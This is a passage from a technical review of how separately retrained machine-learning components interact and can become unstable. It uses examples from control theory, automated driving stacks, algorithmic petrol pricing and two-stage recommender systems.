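When both modules retrain, the deviations grow by a factor of 1.2 each round and exceed the limit in round 7. This growth factor matches the theory. Each module responds to both deviations, so its ratio is √(0.6² + 0.6²), or about 0.85, and the combined constant is √(0.72 + 0.72) = 1.2.

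This failure needs adaptation on both sides. The car would have stayed safe if the teams had frozen both modules at 1, or if only one team had kept retraining. But freezing one module helps only if it happens early. If a module is frozen at v, the other settles at 1.5v, so v must be no more than 2 to keep the other within the limit of 3. The teams therefore have to freeze one module by round 3, well before anything has crossed the limit. If they wait until round 4 or later, the module that keeps retraining will eventually exceed 3.

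Retraining the modules in turn doesn't help much either. If the predictor team retrains until its module settles, then the planner team does the same, and so on, the modules settle at 1.5, then 2.25, then 3.375. The first two releases pass and the third fails.

A smaller starting error only delays the point at which the modules cross the limit. If both had started at 0.01, they would have crossed it in round 32. With monthly retraining, that would be more than two and a half years of apparently normal operation, and for most of that time the deviations would be hard to distinguish from noise.

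### Why the contracts do not close

Suppose the teams in the same example write contracts, and the predictor team assumes that the planner's deviation never exceeds B. The predictor can then settle as high as 0.6B/(1 − 0.6) = 1.5B, so that is the lowest bound its team can guarantee in the long run. To guarantee that the predictor stays within 3, its team must assume that the planner stays within 2, which the planner team can guarantee only by assuming that the predictor stays within about 1.33. Each guarantee is weaker than the assumption it has to support, so no common bound above zero satisfies both contracts.

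The test results were already enough to reveal this. A deviation of 1 in one module led to a deviation of 1.5 in the other, and two modules that amplify each other's deviations cannot keep each other stable. Both teams compared 1.5 with the limit of 3, but they should also have compared it with 1.

If each module's influence on the other falls from 0.6 to 0.3 while its influence on itself stays at 0.6, a bound of B on one module gives a bound of 0.3B/0.4 = 0.75B on the other, and the contracts close. If both deviations are at most 3 in one round, they are at most 0.6 × 3 + 0.3 × 3 = 2.7 in the next, so the assume-guarantee induction holds. If both deviations start at 1, they shrink by 10% a round. The condition of Narang and colleagues also holds, with a combined constant of about 0.95.

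The contracts can still hold under outside disturbances. If changes in traffic add at most d to each module's deviation in every round, a bound of B on one module implies a bound of 0.75B + 2.5d on the other. This is no more than B as long as B is at least 10d. The modules can therefore stay within a limit of 3 indefinitely under disturbances of up to 0.3 per round. In the original version, the corresponding bound is 1.5B + 2.5d, which exceeds B for every positive B, however small the disturbance.

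### The small-gain theorem

Control engineers have used this kind of reasoning since 1966, when George Zames proved the small-gain theorem. A component's gain is the largest factor by which it can amplify a signal. If two components are each stable and the product of their gains is less than 1, the loop that joins them is stable. In the example, both gains are 1.5, so their product is 2.25. With the weaker cross-influence, both gains are 0.75 and their product is about 0.56.

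Saoud, Girard and Fribourg (2021), in *Assume-guarantee contracts for continuous-time systems*, derive a version of the theorem from contracts. They take a component whose output never exceeds a constant c plus g times its largest input so far, and feed the output back as the input. If g is below 1 and the output starts within c/(1 − g), it stays within that bound. With g = 0.75 and c = 2.5d, the bound is again 10d.

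Their proof assumes that the input stays below (c + e)/(1 − g), where e is a small positive number. The output is then at least e below the same bound. Because the output changes continuously, it can't jump that gap, so the guarantee lasts slightly longer than the assumption has been observed to hold. Abadi and Lamport required the same extra step in 1995. Saoud and colleagues prove that loops in general need this step but one-way chains don't. *Compositional Construction of Approximate Abstractions of Interconnected Control Systems* (2015) similarly notes that the small-gain condition always holds when there is no feedback, just as assume-guarantee reasoning is always correct when there is no circularity.

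Only the product of the gains matters, so one module may amplify deviations if the other dampens them enough. Suppose the planner's influence on the predictor stays at 0.6, but the predictor's influence on the planner is only 0.2. The gains are then 1.5 and 0.5, and the contracts close with bounds of 3 for the predictor and 2 for the planner. This pair fails the condition of Narang and colleagues, with a combined constant of about 1.06, even though the deviations shrink to zero, because the condition is sufficient for convergence but not necessary.

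Both conditions also ignore the direction of each influence. If a larger deviation in the predictor pushed the planner's deviation down instead of up, the pair would go from (1, 1) to (1.2, 0), then to (0.72, −0.72), and spiral in towards zero. The gains would still be 1.5 and the combined constant 1.2, so the pair would still fail both tests. Failing a test is therefore a reason to examine the loop. Passing is a guarantee only if the gains really are upper limits, and estimating those for a learned module would mean changing its neighbours and retraining it, probably many times.

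A system can also become unsafe before it settles. Suppose an upstream module's deviation shrinks to 0.6 times its previous value each round, while a downstream module's new deviation is 0.6 times its own previous value plus 2.5 times the upstream module's previous value. If both start at 1, the downstream deviation is 3.1, then 3.36, then 2.92, and it eventually falls to zero. If the safe limit is 3, the system is unsafe for two rounds even though it converges. Lyu, Xu and Hong (2020), in *Small-Gain Theorem for Safety Verification of Interconnected Systems*, explain that the stability versions of the theorem rest on non-negativity assumptions that safety verification cannot meet. They prove a different version using barrier functions, whose sign separates safe states from unsafe ones. *A Small Gain Theorem for Parametric Assume-Guarantee Contracts* extends the approach to other kinds of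 property, including some that require an event to keep recurring. Its example certifies that two connected stretches of motorway will have intermittent congestion.

### Small steps and chaos

So far, each team has refitted its model completely at every round. A more cautious team would move its model only part of the way towards the latest data. Piliouras and Yu (2022), in *Multi-agent Performative Prediction*, examine whether such caution is enough. Their agents all forecast the same outcome, like hedge funds forecasting a price that their own trades will move. The outcome is a baseline plus noise, minus the sum of each agent's forecast times its influence, λᵢ, which would represent a hedge fund's capital. The sum of the λᵢ is the collective influence, L.

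Each agent forecasts with a weighted combination of features, with non-negative weights that add up to 1. In each round it raises the weights that would have reduced its error and lowers the others, by an amount that depends on a learning rate η. Piliouras and Yu prove that, for given influences and under some technical conditions, the agents converge to the stable point if their learning rates are small enough. They also prove that for any fixed learning rate, however small, the agents' behaviour can become chaotic once L is large enough. A market could therefore become chaotic just because more agents join, even if no agent raises its learning rate.

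Chaos here has the meaning that the mathematicians Li and Yorke gave it. There is an uncountable set of starting points from which any two paths repeatedly come arbitrarily close to each other and then separate. The rule is deterministic, but a tiny error in measuring where the agents started makes their later forecasts unpredictable.

A simulation with two features shows how this comes about. If p is the weight on one feature, the update is

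pₜ₊₁/(1 − pₜ₊₁) = pₜ/(1 − pₜ) · exp(−20η(1 + L)(pₜ − 0.7)).

The stable point is p = 0.7 for any values of η and L, and in this model it is also optimal. With η = 0.05 and L = 14, starting at p = 0.2 gives successive values of about 1.00, 0.84, 0.39, 0.98, 0.47 and 0.96. The agents always move in the right direction but overshoot, because they all correct the same error at once and their corrections also shift the outcome.

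Close to 0.7, each round multiplies the remaining distance by 1 − 4.2η(1 + L). The agents settle only if this factor lies between −1 and 1, which requires η(1 + L) to be below about 0.476. At a learning rate of 0.05, L must therefore be below about 8.5. If every agent has an influence of 1, eight agents settle and nine do not. Fourteen agents would need a learning rate of about 0.03 or lower to settle. An assessor who examined only the stable point would see no difference between these cases.

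The model is narrow. The forecasts are linear, the loss is squared error, and the forecasts change the outcome but not the features. The chaos theorem also requires exactly two features that are not too strongly correlated and one learning rate shared by every agent, and its proof starts all the agents from the same model. No one has shown that detectors and planners behave like this. A single agent with enough influence can produce the same chaos, so the result does not depend on having several learners. Having many agents matters because their influences add up.

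### Stability on average over time

The hardness result of Anagnostides and colleagues also applies to groups whose combined constant exceeds 1, although the two-module example is small enough to solve by hand. They also prove that any algorithm needs exponentially many retraining steps to find a stable point in the worst case. This second result doesn't depend on unproven assumptions about which problems are hard.

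In 2026, Farina and Perdomo offered a way around the problem for groups as well as single learners. Each learner uses a no-regret algorithm on its own data, and the group then deploys the whole combination of models from one past round, chosen at random. The resulting mixture is approximately stable for every learner at once.

The theorem has no joint condition on the learners' ratios and no limit on the number of learners or how strongly they influence the data. It does require bounded losses and algorithms that achieve low regret, and the algorithms that Farina and Perdomo discuss rely on convex losses. They prove a similar result for data that depend on the whole history of deployed models, which suits drivers who remember last month's forecasts. These results don't contradict the chaos theorem, because that theorem keeps the learning rate fixed, while the version of gradient descent that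 Farina and Perdomo analyse takes smaller steps over the rounds.

We can infer little from the guarantee about any one combination that is actually running. Suppose the two modules from the earlier example, with a cross-influence of 0.6, are limited to settings between −5 and 5. Each team uses the traffic app's no-regret method, retraining on all past data instead of the latest round. The deviations then grow much more slowly and cross the safety limit after about 160 rounds instead of 7. After about 2,000 rounds they reach 5 and stay there. Based on the data, each team would then choose a setting of 6, but 5 is the closest value allowed, so neither team has any reason to change its module.

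The mixture is stable, as the theorem guarantees, but over time one unsafe combination comes to make up almost all of it. The loss never included the limit of 3. Stable solutions can also predict poorly. Farina and Perdomo cite earlier proofs that, in the worst cases, a stable solution has the highest performative risk of any solution.

The mixture also consists of whole combinations of module versions, rather than a separate list of versions for each module. Suppose successive detectors alternately overestimate and underestimate distances by a metre, and each planner has learned to correct the detector it ran with. Every pair that ran together works, but if engineers roll back the planner by one version and leave the detector alone, the car's distances are wrong by two metres. The theorem covers only the pairs that ran together, so a team relying on it would have to store, test and restore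 the modules as sets.

Farina and Perdomo use averaging to turn a single learner's mixture into one stable model. That method is not guaranteed to work here, because the two modules have a combined constant of 1.2.

### Learners that divide the users between them

Several learners can also do better than one. In *Emergent specialization from participation dynamics and multi-learner retraining*, Dean, Curmei and colleagues (2022) study services that retrain on their current users while users move towards whichever service predicts best for them.

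Suppose half the users need a prediction of 0 and the other half need 10. A single service that minimises squared error will predict 5 and be wrong by 5 for everybody. If two services start at 4 and 6, each group chooses the service whose prediction is closer to what it needs. Each service then retrains on users who all need the same prediction, and both end up exactly right.

Dean and colleagues prove that in their model every stable equilibrium, meaning one that attracts nearby states, places each group of users at a single service. Under mild assumptions, the division of users with the lowest total loss is one of these stable equilibria. In earlier work on single services, by contrast, the sampling loop drives badly served groups away.

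The benefit depends on users being free to leave. A planner in a car can't switch to another detector when its own becomes unsuitable, and it can't stop using detections on foggy days. The model also assumes that each group's data stay the same whichever service the group uses, so a service affects who uses it but not what those people do. Specialisation also makes a service's own scores less informative. A service that has lost all its younger users may score very well on those who remain but perform badly for any young person who comes back.

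### One pricing algorithm or two

Field evidence on several adapting systems is scarce, but some comes from petrol stations. These are rival firms, not modules of one stack, and a higher price is a different kind of harm from a collision. However, researchers can compare places where one party installed a pricing algorithm with places where both did, which engineers can rarely do.

Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied petrol stations in Germany, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. No public record showed which stations used it, so the researchers looked for abrupt changes in how each station set its prices. They found most of these changes around the time the software spread. Stations that adopted the software may have differed from those that didn't, so the researchers used decisions by brand headquarters to help separate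 the software's effect from the effect of those differences.

In a working-paper version, Assad and her co-authors report that adoption raised margins by 9%, but only at stations with local competitors. In markets with exactly two stations, margins did not change when one adopted, and rose by 28% when both did. Harrington (2024) quotes a later version with the same pattern in markets with three stations, where margins increased only if all three adopted.

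A trial of the software at one station, with a competitor across the road that didn't use it, would have found nothing to worry about. The software also had no effect at monopoly stations. This counts against the simplest alternative explanation, that the software just manages costs or demand better, because a monopolist would gain from that too.

It is less clear that adaptation was the cause. Two programs might learn from each other's responses that price cuts don't pay, but two fixed programs that quickly match every price change could also discourage cuts. Comparing markets with one adopter to markets with two shows that the combination matters, but it can't separate these explanations. To separate them, researchers would need to observe a market where both stations kept using the software with its learning switched off. If margins stayed high there, the cause would be the combination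 of pricing rules, and a joint test of the two programs could have found it before either station installed them.

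## Evidence from automated driving

Engineers can freeze one module of a driving stack, replace another, and rerun a simulated car through the same junction. Nobody outside the companies could switch off the learning in two rivals' pricing software to run a similar test. Most published driving experiments change one module at a time, but a few let perception and planning adapt together.

A working stack has many more parts than the detector, predictor and planner in the earlier examples. In *A First Look at the Integration of Machine Learning Models*, Peng, Yang and colleagues (2020) searched the source code of Baidu's Apollo 5.0 and found 28 learned models in about 620,000 lines. These models recognise traffic lights, lanes and obstacles, and predict where other road users will go. The models don't all run at once. For example, developers choose one of four camera-based obstacle detectors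 in a configuration file.

The models depend on each other. The traffic-light detector passes its boxes to one of three recognisers, depending on the shape of the light. The trajectory predictors combine the recorded movements of other cars with the output of the lane models. The lane models also help calibrate the camera, and Apollo uses that calibration to process the detected obstacles. Retraining a lane model could therefore shift the estimated position of a pedestrian even if the obstacle detector stayed the same.

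Ordinary code between the models adds further dependencies. The default confidence threshold is 0.95 for one lane model and 0.4 for the camera obstacle detector, so a retrained model with slightly lower scores could lose detections that its predecessor kept. Other code hides mistakes, such as a tracker that fills in a traffic light's colour from the previous moments when the recogniser briefly loses it. Peng and colleagues found too few tests overall. *Moving Forward* (2024) reports that Apollo 9.0 still has separate networks for camera images, lidar, traffic lights and lanes.

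Uber (2020) described similar dependencies in its self-driving division's stack. The chain of code, datasets and models behind detection, path prediction and planning was at least 15 levels deep in some cases. Engineers first tested a new model by itself, then measured safety and comfort for the whole vehicle, partly to catch problems that the update had caused in other components. The company did not report how often updates caused such problems.

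End-to-end designs train more of the chain together. Some turn camera images directly into steering commands. Others, such as UniAD, keep recognisable perception and prediction parts but connect them with learned vectors. *Perception in Plan* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) couples the parts even more tightly by letting the planner's candidate paths determine where the perception module looks.

### Replacing a perception encoder

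Li and colleagues tested what happens when the perception part of an end-to-end system changes but the driving policy stays the same. Their car had four cameras and a lidar and drove in CARLA, a widely used simulator. An encoder compressed the sensor readings into a vector. During training, a decoder turned this vector into a labelled overhead map of the surroundings, and the encoder learned to make that map accurate. The driving policy learned separately, by trial and error, and took the vector as input instead of the map.

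They then trained a second encoder with the same design, data and labels, but from a different random start. Its map score was 0.586, compared with 0.593 for the original. This score measures how well the labelled regions overlap the true ones, and a perfect match scores 1. When they connected the new encoder to the old policy, the driving score fell from 98.58 to 34.91 out of 100. The driving score combines the share of the route completed with penalties for collisions and other offences. On average, the car completed 54% of its route instead of all of it.

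The map score did not reveal the problem because each encoder had its own decoder, which had learned the convention specific to that encoder. With the original decoder, the new encoder's map score was only 0.203.

Li and colleagues also tried two larger changes. In one, the new encoder had learned from six cameras in different positions. In the other, it had learned from nuScenes, a dataset of real driving in Boston and Singapore, but had to work in the simulator. They compared four repairs:

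- Retraining started everything after the encoder again from random values.
- Fine-tuning continued training the old policy and the model that supports it.
- A linear translator converted new vectors into old ones with a single matrix and an offset, fitted to 2,048 pairs of vectors.
- A convolutional translator, a small network layer, learned the conversion in one pass through data from the simulator. The encoder and policy stayed frozen.

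| Driving score after the change | New random start | Different sensors | Real-world training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 34.91 | 15.31 | 34.76 |
| Retraining | 99.12 | 97.56 | 35.10 |
| Fine-tuning | 96.24 | 97.97 | 31.35 |
| Linear translator | 96.00 | 43.79 | 35.63 |
| Convolutional translator | 98.51 | 91.19 | 89.88 |

After a new random start, one matrix was enough to recover nearly all the lost performance, so the two encoders had evidently learned much the same information but arranged it differently. The sensor change required the more flexible translator, and even then the car scored lower than it had originally. The car completed 97% of its route, so penalties for how it drove made up about two thirds of the points missing from a perfect score.

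The result for real-world training data is the most surprising, because retraining and fine-tuning hardly helped. However, the translator had the advantage of learning from labelled simulator scenes, while the policy had to learn what the unfamiliar vectors meant from the results of its own driving. The new encoder needed the labelled data, since its map score in the simulator was only 0.178 with its own decoder, compared with 0.499 with the translator and the old decoder. The experiment shows that labelled data at the interface can compensate for a poor match, but not that a policy retrained with similar labels would fail.

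The translators also took much less time. For the sensor change, retraining took 22.18 hours and fine-tuning about 19, compared with 0.91 hours for the convolutional translator and about a minute for the linear one. Retraining needed 70,000 further steps of simulated driving and fine-tuning needed 50,000, while the translators needed none. The paper's abstract gives the reduction from 22.18 to 0.91 hours alongside the real-world result, but the detailed figures are for the sensor change.

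All the driving took place in one simulator and one scenario, a right turn without traffic lights followed by a merge into dense traffic. Each route was about 300 metres long. Li and colleagues studied seven kinds of change but tested driving with only three of them, and judged the other four only by perception scores. Better perception scores do not always mean better driving. The linear translator had a better map score after the real-world change than after the sensor change (0.390 compared with 0.313), but the car drove worse after the real-world change. The policy was also unusually sensitive to changes in the vector, so other designs might lose less driving performance.

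Only one of the two components changed in this experiment, so it shows entanglement without co-adaptation. The failure would be easy to catch, since a single closed-loop test of the new pair would show a drop of more than 60 points. A loss of about one point, like the drop in car detection in the KITTI study, would be much easier to miss.

### Adapting perception and planning during use

*Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (Fang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that adapts both perception and planning while the system is running. The method adjusts the scale and offset values in selected normalisation layers, which keep the signals inside a network within a useful range. In UniAD, it adjusts 30,208 of about 132 million parameters, including 5,120 in the planning part.

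Two signals guide the updates, and neither needs labels. The first is the uncertainty of the perception outputs. If the detector gives an object a probability q, its uncertainty is −q log q − (1 − q) log(1 − q), which is highest at q = 0.5 and zero at 0 or 1. Reducing it makes the detector more confident, though it may become more confident in a wrong answer. For the second signal, the system recalculates an earlier plan and measures the squared distance between where that plan would have put the car by now and where the car actually is. The method minimises the sum of the two.

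A guard then keeps every adjusted parameter within 0.005 of a running average of its recent values and rejects any update that doesn't reduce the second error. Unlike the TaxiNet monitor, this guard doesn't check a safety requirement.

Fang and colleagues added heavy noise to the nuScenes camera images. UniAD's collision rate, which measures how often its planned paths would hit something, rose from 0.29% to 0.95%. Adaptation reduced it as follows:

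| Signals used | Collision rate without the guard | Collision rate with the guard |
|---|---|---|
| Perception only | 0.92% | 0.83% |
| Planning only | 0.92% | 0.99% |
| Both | 0.81% | 0.72% |

Adaptation using the perception signal alone removed only 4.5% of the added collisions. Adding the guard raised this to 18.9%, but the guard uses the planning error, so that version isn't purely perceptual. Adaptation using both signals and the guard removed 34.8%. In a separate comparison, earlier methods that adapted only perception removed at most 16.7%.

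With the guard, the planning signal alone reduced the average error between the planned and recorded paths from 1.38 to 1.29 metres, but collisions increased. The signal rewards agreement with the car's own movement and contains no direct information about hitting other people.

Updates can also accumulate harmfully. Midway through the recorded scenes, another driving model, SparseDrive, had an average path error of 1.33 metres without adaptation, 1.39 metres with adaptation but no guard, and 1.28 metres with both. The method also depends on an accurate estimate of the car's position. When Fang and colleagues added severe positioning errors to UniAD's inputs, adaptation no longer improved its path.

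These tests used recordings, which makes the planning signal more informative than it might be on the road. In a recording, the car's actual position shows where a human driver went, so it can later serve as the correct answer for the plan. But a car that follows its own plan will usually end up close to where it planned to be, even if the plan was bad.

Closed-loop results are therefore more relevant, but few exist. Fang and colleagues ran five driving models on ten simulated routes each, again with heavy noise. Adaptation raised every model's driving score by about 4 to 9 points. The number of routes with a collision fell for three models, in the best case from seven to four, and stayed the same for the other two. When they tried several settings, they reported the one with the highest driving score after adaptation, so the gains may be somewhat overstated.

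In the nuScenes tests, the parameters returned to their original values at the start of each scene. The tests therefore can't show whether perception and planning would drift together over weeks of driving. If a company let the changes persist, each car would soon have its own untested version of the stack.

*OEL-AD* (Jin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) updates the upstream perception and prediction modules when the planner is too uncertain about which path to choose. It compares the forecast position of each important object with the position detected at the next moment. When a model trained in Singapore was tested on recordings from Boston, adaptation reduced its collision rate over three seconds from 0.459% to 0.377%, while its detection score was almost unchanged, going from 0.2453 to 0.2454.

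An engineer who monitored only the detection score would have missed this improvement and could miss a deterioration the same way. The perception component's own outputs also serve as the "correct" answers for its update, so a pedestrian it never detects produces no error to learn from.

A system can also be improved without changing any network. *ROSE-Drive* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) kept its driving models frozen and used coding agents to revise the surrounding software between test stages. This software decides, for example, when a specialised merging routine should control the speed while the model steers. On routes reserved for testing, the driving score rose from 25 to 52 for one model and from 22 to 47 for a second, which had not been used to develop the stages. Engineers can test each stage before release because it is a fixed version, but each revision can also put the frozen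 models in situations that are new to them.

### The loop through the road

The planner acts on the outputs of perception and prediction, and its actions change the traffic they observe and forecast next. Suppose another car is waiting to merge. If one predictor forecasts that it will pull out, the planner brakes, a gap opens, and the car pulls out. If a second predictor forecasts that it will wait, the planner keeps its speed, the gap stays closed, and the car waits. Each forecast comes true when the planner acts on it, but a recording can contain only one of these outcomes, so an open-loop test would count one of the predictors as wrong.

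*What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?* (2023) calls this difference between recorded and live responses the dynamics gap. It finds that a predictor's speed matters as well as its accuracy. At 15 metres per second, a car travels 3 metres while it waits 0.2 seconds for a forecast, so a slower predictor can lead to worse driving even if its forecasts are more accurate.

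In *Closing the Loop*, Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues (2025) connected leading predictors to planners and found that greater open-loop accuracy did not always lead to better driving. In some cases, versions of the predictors with up to 86% fewer parameters led to equally good or better driving. Driving performance also depended on how well the predictor suited the planner and whether its forecasts stayed consistent over time. For example, a forecast that keeps switching between left and right may be accurate on average but still make the planner brake repeatedly.

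*Measuring What Matters* (2025) similarly found only a weak relationship between driving performance and average displacement error, the mean distance between forecast and actual positions. At a junction, the planner needs forecasts of everything another driver might plausibly do, but this error measures only how close the forecasts came to what the driver did.

Complete driving systems show the same pattern. In results that Zhang and colleagues collected for Bench2Drive, a simulated benchmark, UniAD-Base had an average path error of 0.73 metres and a closed-loop driving score of 45.81. TCP-traj, which had learned partly from the internal features of an expert driving system, had more than twice the error, at 1.70 metres, but scored 59.90. Among the six systems that had both figures and had not learned from an expert's features, lower error went with a higher driving score, with one small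 exception.

Better open-loop measures help predict closed-loop driving. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) compared eight systems on Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark, and NAVSIM, which scores short plans against recorded traffic that doesn't react. The overall NAVSIM score, which combines safety, comfort and progress, ranked the systems much as Bench2Drive did, with a correlation of 0.90, though a few systems changed places. NAVSIM's measure of progress along the route had a correlation of 0.83 with the closed-loop score, but its collision measure had only 0.45, which could easily be chance with eight systems. The closed-loop score also penalised cautious systems for driving slowly or running out of time, so the low figure doesn't necessarily mean that NAVSIM overlooked crashes.

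The best evidence for open-loop testing comes from *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025), which trained models of one family with increasing amounts of computation. The larger training runs produced better forecasts and fewer closed-loop failures. The paper contrasts this with studies such as the one by Bouzidi and colleagues, which compared different models. The two results are compatible, because a better open-loop score is more trustworthy when the new version is a larger model of the same kind than when it has a different design or was trained on different data.

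Guan and colleagues add that closed-loop scores have weaknesses too, because they depend on the simulator, the low-level controller and chance events. They recommend combining tests on real recordings with tests in which other traffic reacts.

The models in these comparisons stayed fixed while they drove, so the loop through the road can cause problems without any learning. Components can co-adapt through this loop when developers retrain them on drives their own system produced, as the two teams did in the earlier example of increasingly assertive merging.

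### Crashes and recalls

In March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object. Each time the classification changed, the system stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path, so it failed to recognise that she was steadily crossing the road. When it identified an emergency, a built-in one-second delay, intended to prevent braking for false alarms, postponed its response.

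The board gave the safety driver's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and criticised Uber's safety management. The software failed through an interaction between perception, prediction and the braking logic. None of these components had to adapt to the others for this to happen, because a system with fixed components would discard the same history and apply the same delay. A test that checked only whether the detector had registered an object on the road could have recorded a success several seconds before the crash.

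In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her and stopped, but then tried to pull over and dragged her about 6 metres. Its software had misclassified the collision as a side impact, which triggered a response that would have been reasonable after a real side impact. Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles so that they would stay stopped after similar collisions.

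In 2025, Waymo recalled about 1,200 robotaxis to update their software after collisions with gates and chains, and later issued another recall because its cars could pass stopped school buses. Zoox recalled 270 vehicles that year after one of its robotaxis in Las Vegas wrongly predicted another car's movement and crashed into it. The Zoox crash involved both prediction and planning, but a wrong forecast from a fixed predictor is enough to explain it.

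No one has publicly traced any of these crashes or recalls to co-adaptation. This is only weak evidence that co-adaptation is harmless, since an investigation of the software in the crashed car would not normally reveal it. Investigators would also need to know which module's outputs had gone into another's training data, and to replay the crash with earlier combinations of versions. Uber's 2020 system for tracking datasets and models recorded what each version had been built from, which would help investigators do this.

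### The dispute over modular and end-to-end designs

Supporters of modular designs argue that they are easier to assure because engineers can see each module's output. Kapse (2026), in *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures*, gives the usual argument that if the car behaves strangely, engineers can trace the fault to a module and replace it without extensive changes elsewhere. Kapse adds that with an end-to-end network, it is often difficult to find the source of an error or justify a decision.

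Supporters of end-to-end designs reply that separate modules pass on each other's mistakes. A detector that misreads a traffic light can make the planner choose a dangerous path. Modules also discard useful information, for example by reducing a complicated scene to boxes and labels. Joint training lets perception keep the information that helps the car drive.

Replacing a component looks less easy than promised, given Apollo's thresholds and Uber's need to check other components after an update. Still, thresholds and boxes are easier to check by rule than learned vectors.

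Many end-to-end systems produce maps or detected objects that engineers can inspect, but these outputs are reliable evidence about the planner's input only if the planner uses them. In Li and colleagues' experiment, the replacement encoder's own decoder produced a good map from the encoder's vector, while the policy drove badly from the same vector.

End-to-end developers can instead assure the system as a whole, which avoids having to combine evidence about its parts but requires a lot of testing. Suppose the car may have at most one serious crash per 10 million miles. To show this with 95% confidence, a team would have to drive about 30 million miles without a serious crash, and a new version would need fresh evidence. Simulation reduces the cost, but then the evidence also depends on the simulator. Modular developers can find many faults with cheaper tests of individual parts, but they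 still have to test the whole car.

How a team updates its system may matter more than whether the system is called end-to-end or modular. A team that retrains an end-to-end system as a unit has one new version to test. In a modular stack with written limits at each interface, the team can check whether a new module respects those limits. The hardest design to assure is a mixture in which different teams separately update modules that exchange learned vectors. No one can write down limits for those interfaces, and testing one combination of versions gives little assurance about the next.

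## Evidence from recommender systems

Recommender systems change far more often than driving stacks, and they learn from data that their own recommendations helped produce. Platforms with more than 10 million monthly users run from 10,000 to more than 100,000 experiments a year, according to *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026). Separate teams often own the components. One team may predict clicks, another ratings and another the quality of each item, according to *Practical Compositional Fairness* (Wang, Thain and colleagues, 2019).

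Many platforms, including YouTube, LinkedIn and Pinterest, recommend items in two stages because they can't run their best model on billions of items every time somebody opens the app. Several fast, simple models called nominators each pick a few candidates from a large pool, and a slower, more accurate ranker then chooses which of them to show. Both stages learn from clicks and other reactions, but people can react only to what the ranker showed them. The ranker's choices therefore determine which of a nominator's suggestions produce training data, and the ranker can learn only about items that the nominators picked.

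Safety for a recommender means limiting how much harmful material people see, treating groups fairly, and not changing users' preferences in ways they would not have changed otherwise. Most experiments instead measure clicks, viewing time or variety, which are only indirect evidence about these three goals.

### What the ranker never gets to choose

Hron, Krauth and colleagues (2021), in *On component interactions in two-stage recommender systems*, divide a system's losses between its two stages. They measure regret, which is the reward that the system misses by not showing the best item. In round t, let r*ₜ be the reward of the best item in the whole pool, r̃ₜ the reward of the best nominated item, and rₜ the reward of the item that the ranker shows. Then

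Σ(r*ₜ − rₜ) = Σ(r*ₜ − r̃ₜ) + Σ(r̃ₜ − rₜ).

The first sum on the right is the nominators' regret and the second is the ranker's. If the best film in the catalogue is worth 0.9 to a viewer, the best nominated film 0.6 and the film shown 0.5, the nominators' regret is 0.3 and the ranker's is 0.1. The equation is just arithmetic, so it also holds for a score that penalises harmful items. If every nominated item is harmful and the ranker has to show one, even a perfect ranker will show a harmful item.

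They then ran simulations on artificial data and on Amazon reviews converted into a recommendation task. Each nominator received only some of an item's features, while the ranker received all of them. The two-stage systems did much better than a single model restricted in the same way as a nominator. On the Amazon data, most of the regret came from the nominators when there were few of them, and mainly from the ranker when there were more. About a tenth of the Amazon choices earned a reward, so ten nominators picking at random from separate pools would offer the ranker at least one good item about 65% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁰). A nominator that scores very poorly on its own can therefore be quite useful as one of ten.

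One guarantee does carry over from a component to the system. Some ranking algorithms have a limit on their regret that holds for any sequence of candidate lists, even lists chosen by an adversary. Hron and colleagues prove that such a limit still applies when the lists come from nominators that are also learning. The crosswind controller's contract was similar. It covered every input in a declared range, so it still held when upstream components changed. However, the limit on regret covers only the ranker's share.

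Nominators have no such protection, as a three-item example from the paper's proof shows. Items A, B and C have average rewards of 0.25, 0.5 and 1. One nominator handles A, and another handles B and C. The second nominator uses only two features, and A's values on them are the exact negatives of C's. If its linear model is trained on data about all three items, it must therefore predict opposite rewards for A and C. The best fit estimates C's reward as (1 − 0.25)/2 = 0.375. The estimate for B is correct at 0.5, so the nominator puts forward B. The ranker can then choose only between A and B, and the user receives an average reward of 0.5. Picking at random from all three items would average 0.58.

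In this example, the nominator estimates C correctly if it is trained only on its own items. More data would not correct the estimate, because the nominator already has unlimited data. But neither training on its own items nor training on all items is safe in general. Hron and colleagues also construct a four-item case in which training on its own items makes the nominator choose an item worth 1/6 over one worth 1, while training on all items leads it to the best item.

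The paper's abstract describes this result as performance "on par with uniformly random recommendations". Under the theorem, regret can grow in proportion to the number of rounds, in which case the system never stops making the same mistake. The cases are constructed, the models are linear, and the division of items between nominators is close to the worst possible. The failure also doesn't require co-adaptation. If engineers froze the nominators and the ranker after training, the system would still show B, and testing the assembled system against the full pool would reveal the loss.

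### A good ranker that starves its nominator

A related failure does depend on how the modules learn. Recommenders have to explore, sometimes showing an item to find out whether people like it. LinUCB, a popular exploration rule, adds a bonus to each item's predicted reward, and the bonus is larger when the prediction is less certain. Showing the item produces data that reduces the uncertainty, so the bonus shrinks. In a single-stage system, LinUCB's regret is close to the lowest any method can achieve, and its average regret per round tends to zero.

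*Exploration in two-stage recommender systems* (Hron, Krauth and colleagues, 2020) shows how the rule can fail when both stages use it. Again there are three items, now worth 0.5, 0.25 and 0.75. The first nominator handles only the first item, and the second handles the other two. The ranker has run long enough to have accurate estimates of all three values. The second nominator is new, and its estimate for the 0.25 item is still uncertain, so it nominates that item to explore it. The ranker correctly ranks the first nominator's item, worth 0.5, higher. Because the 0.25 item is never shown, the second nominator gets no feedback on it and keeps nominating it. The best item, worth 0.75, rarely reaches the ranker. The system loses about 0.25 in nearly every round, or around 2,500 over 10,000 rounds.

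Hron and colleagues call this a deadlock. A less trained ranker would have shown the poor item a few times, and the nominator would have learned from the results to drop it. In their simulations, training the ranker more made the ordinary two-stage system worse. This resembles a self-defeating improvement, except that the damaged module is upstream of the one that improved. The deadlock also doesn't require both modules to change, since the ranker in the example has nothing left to learn.

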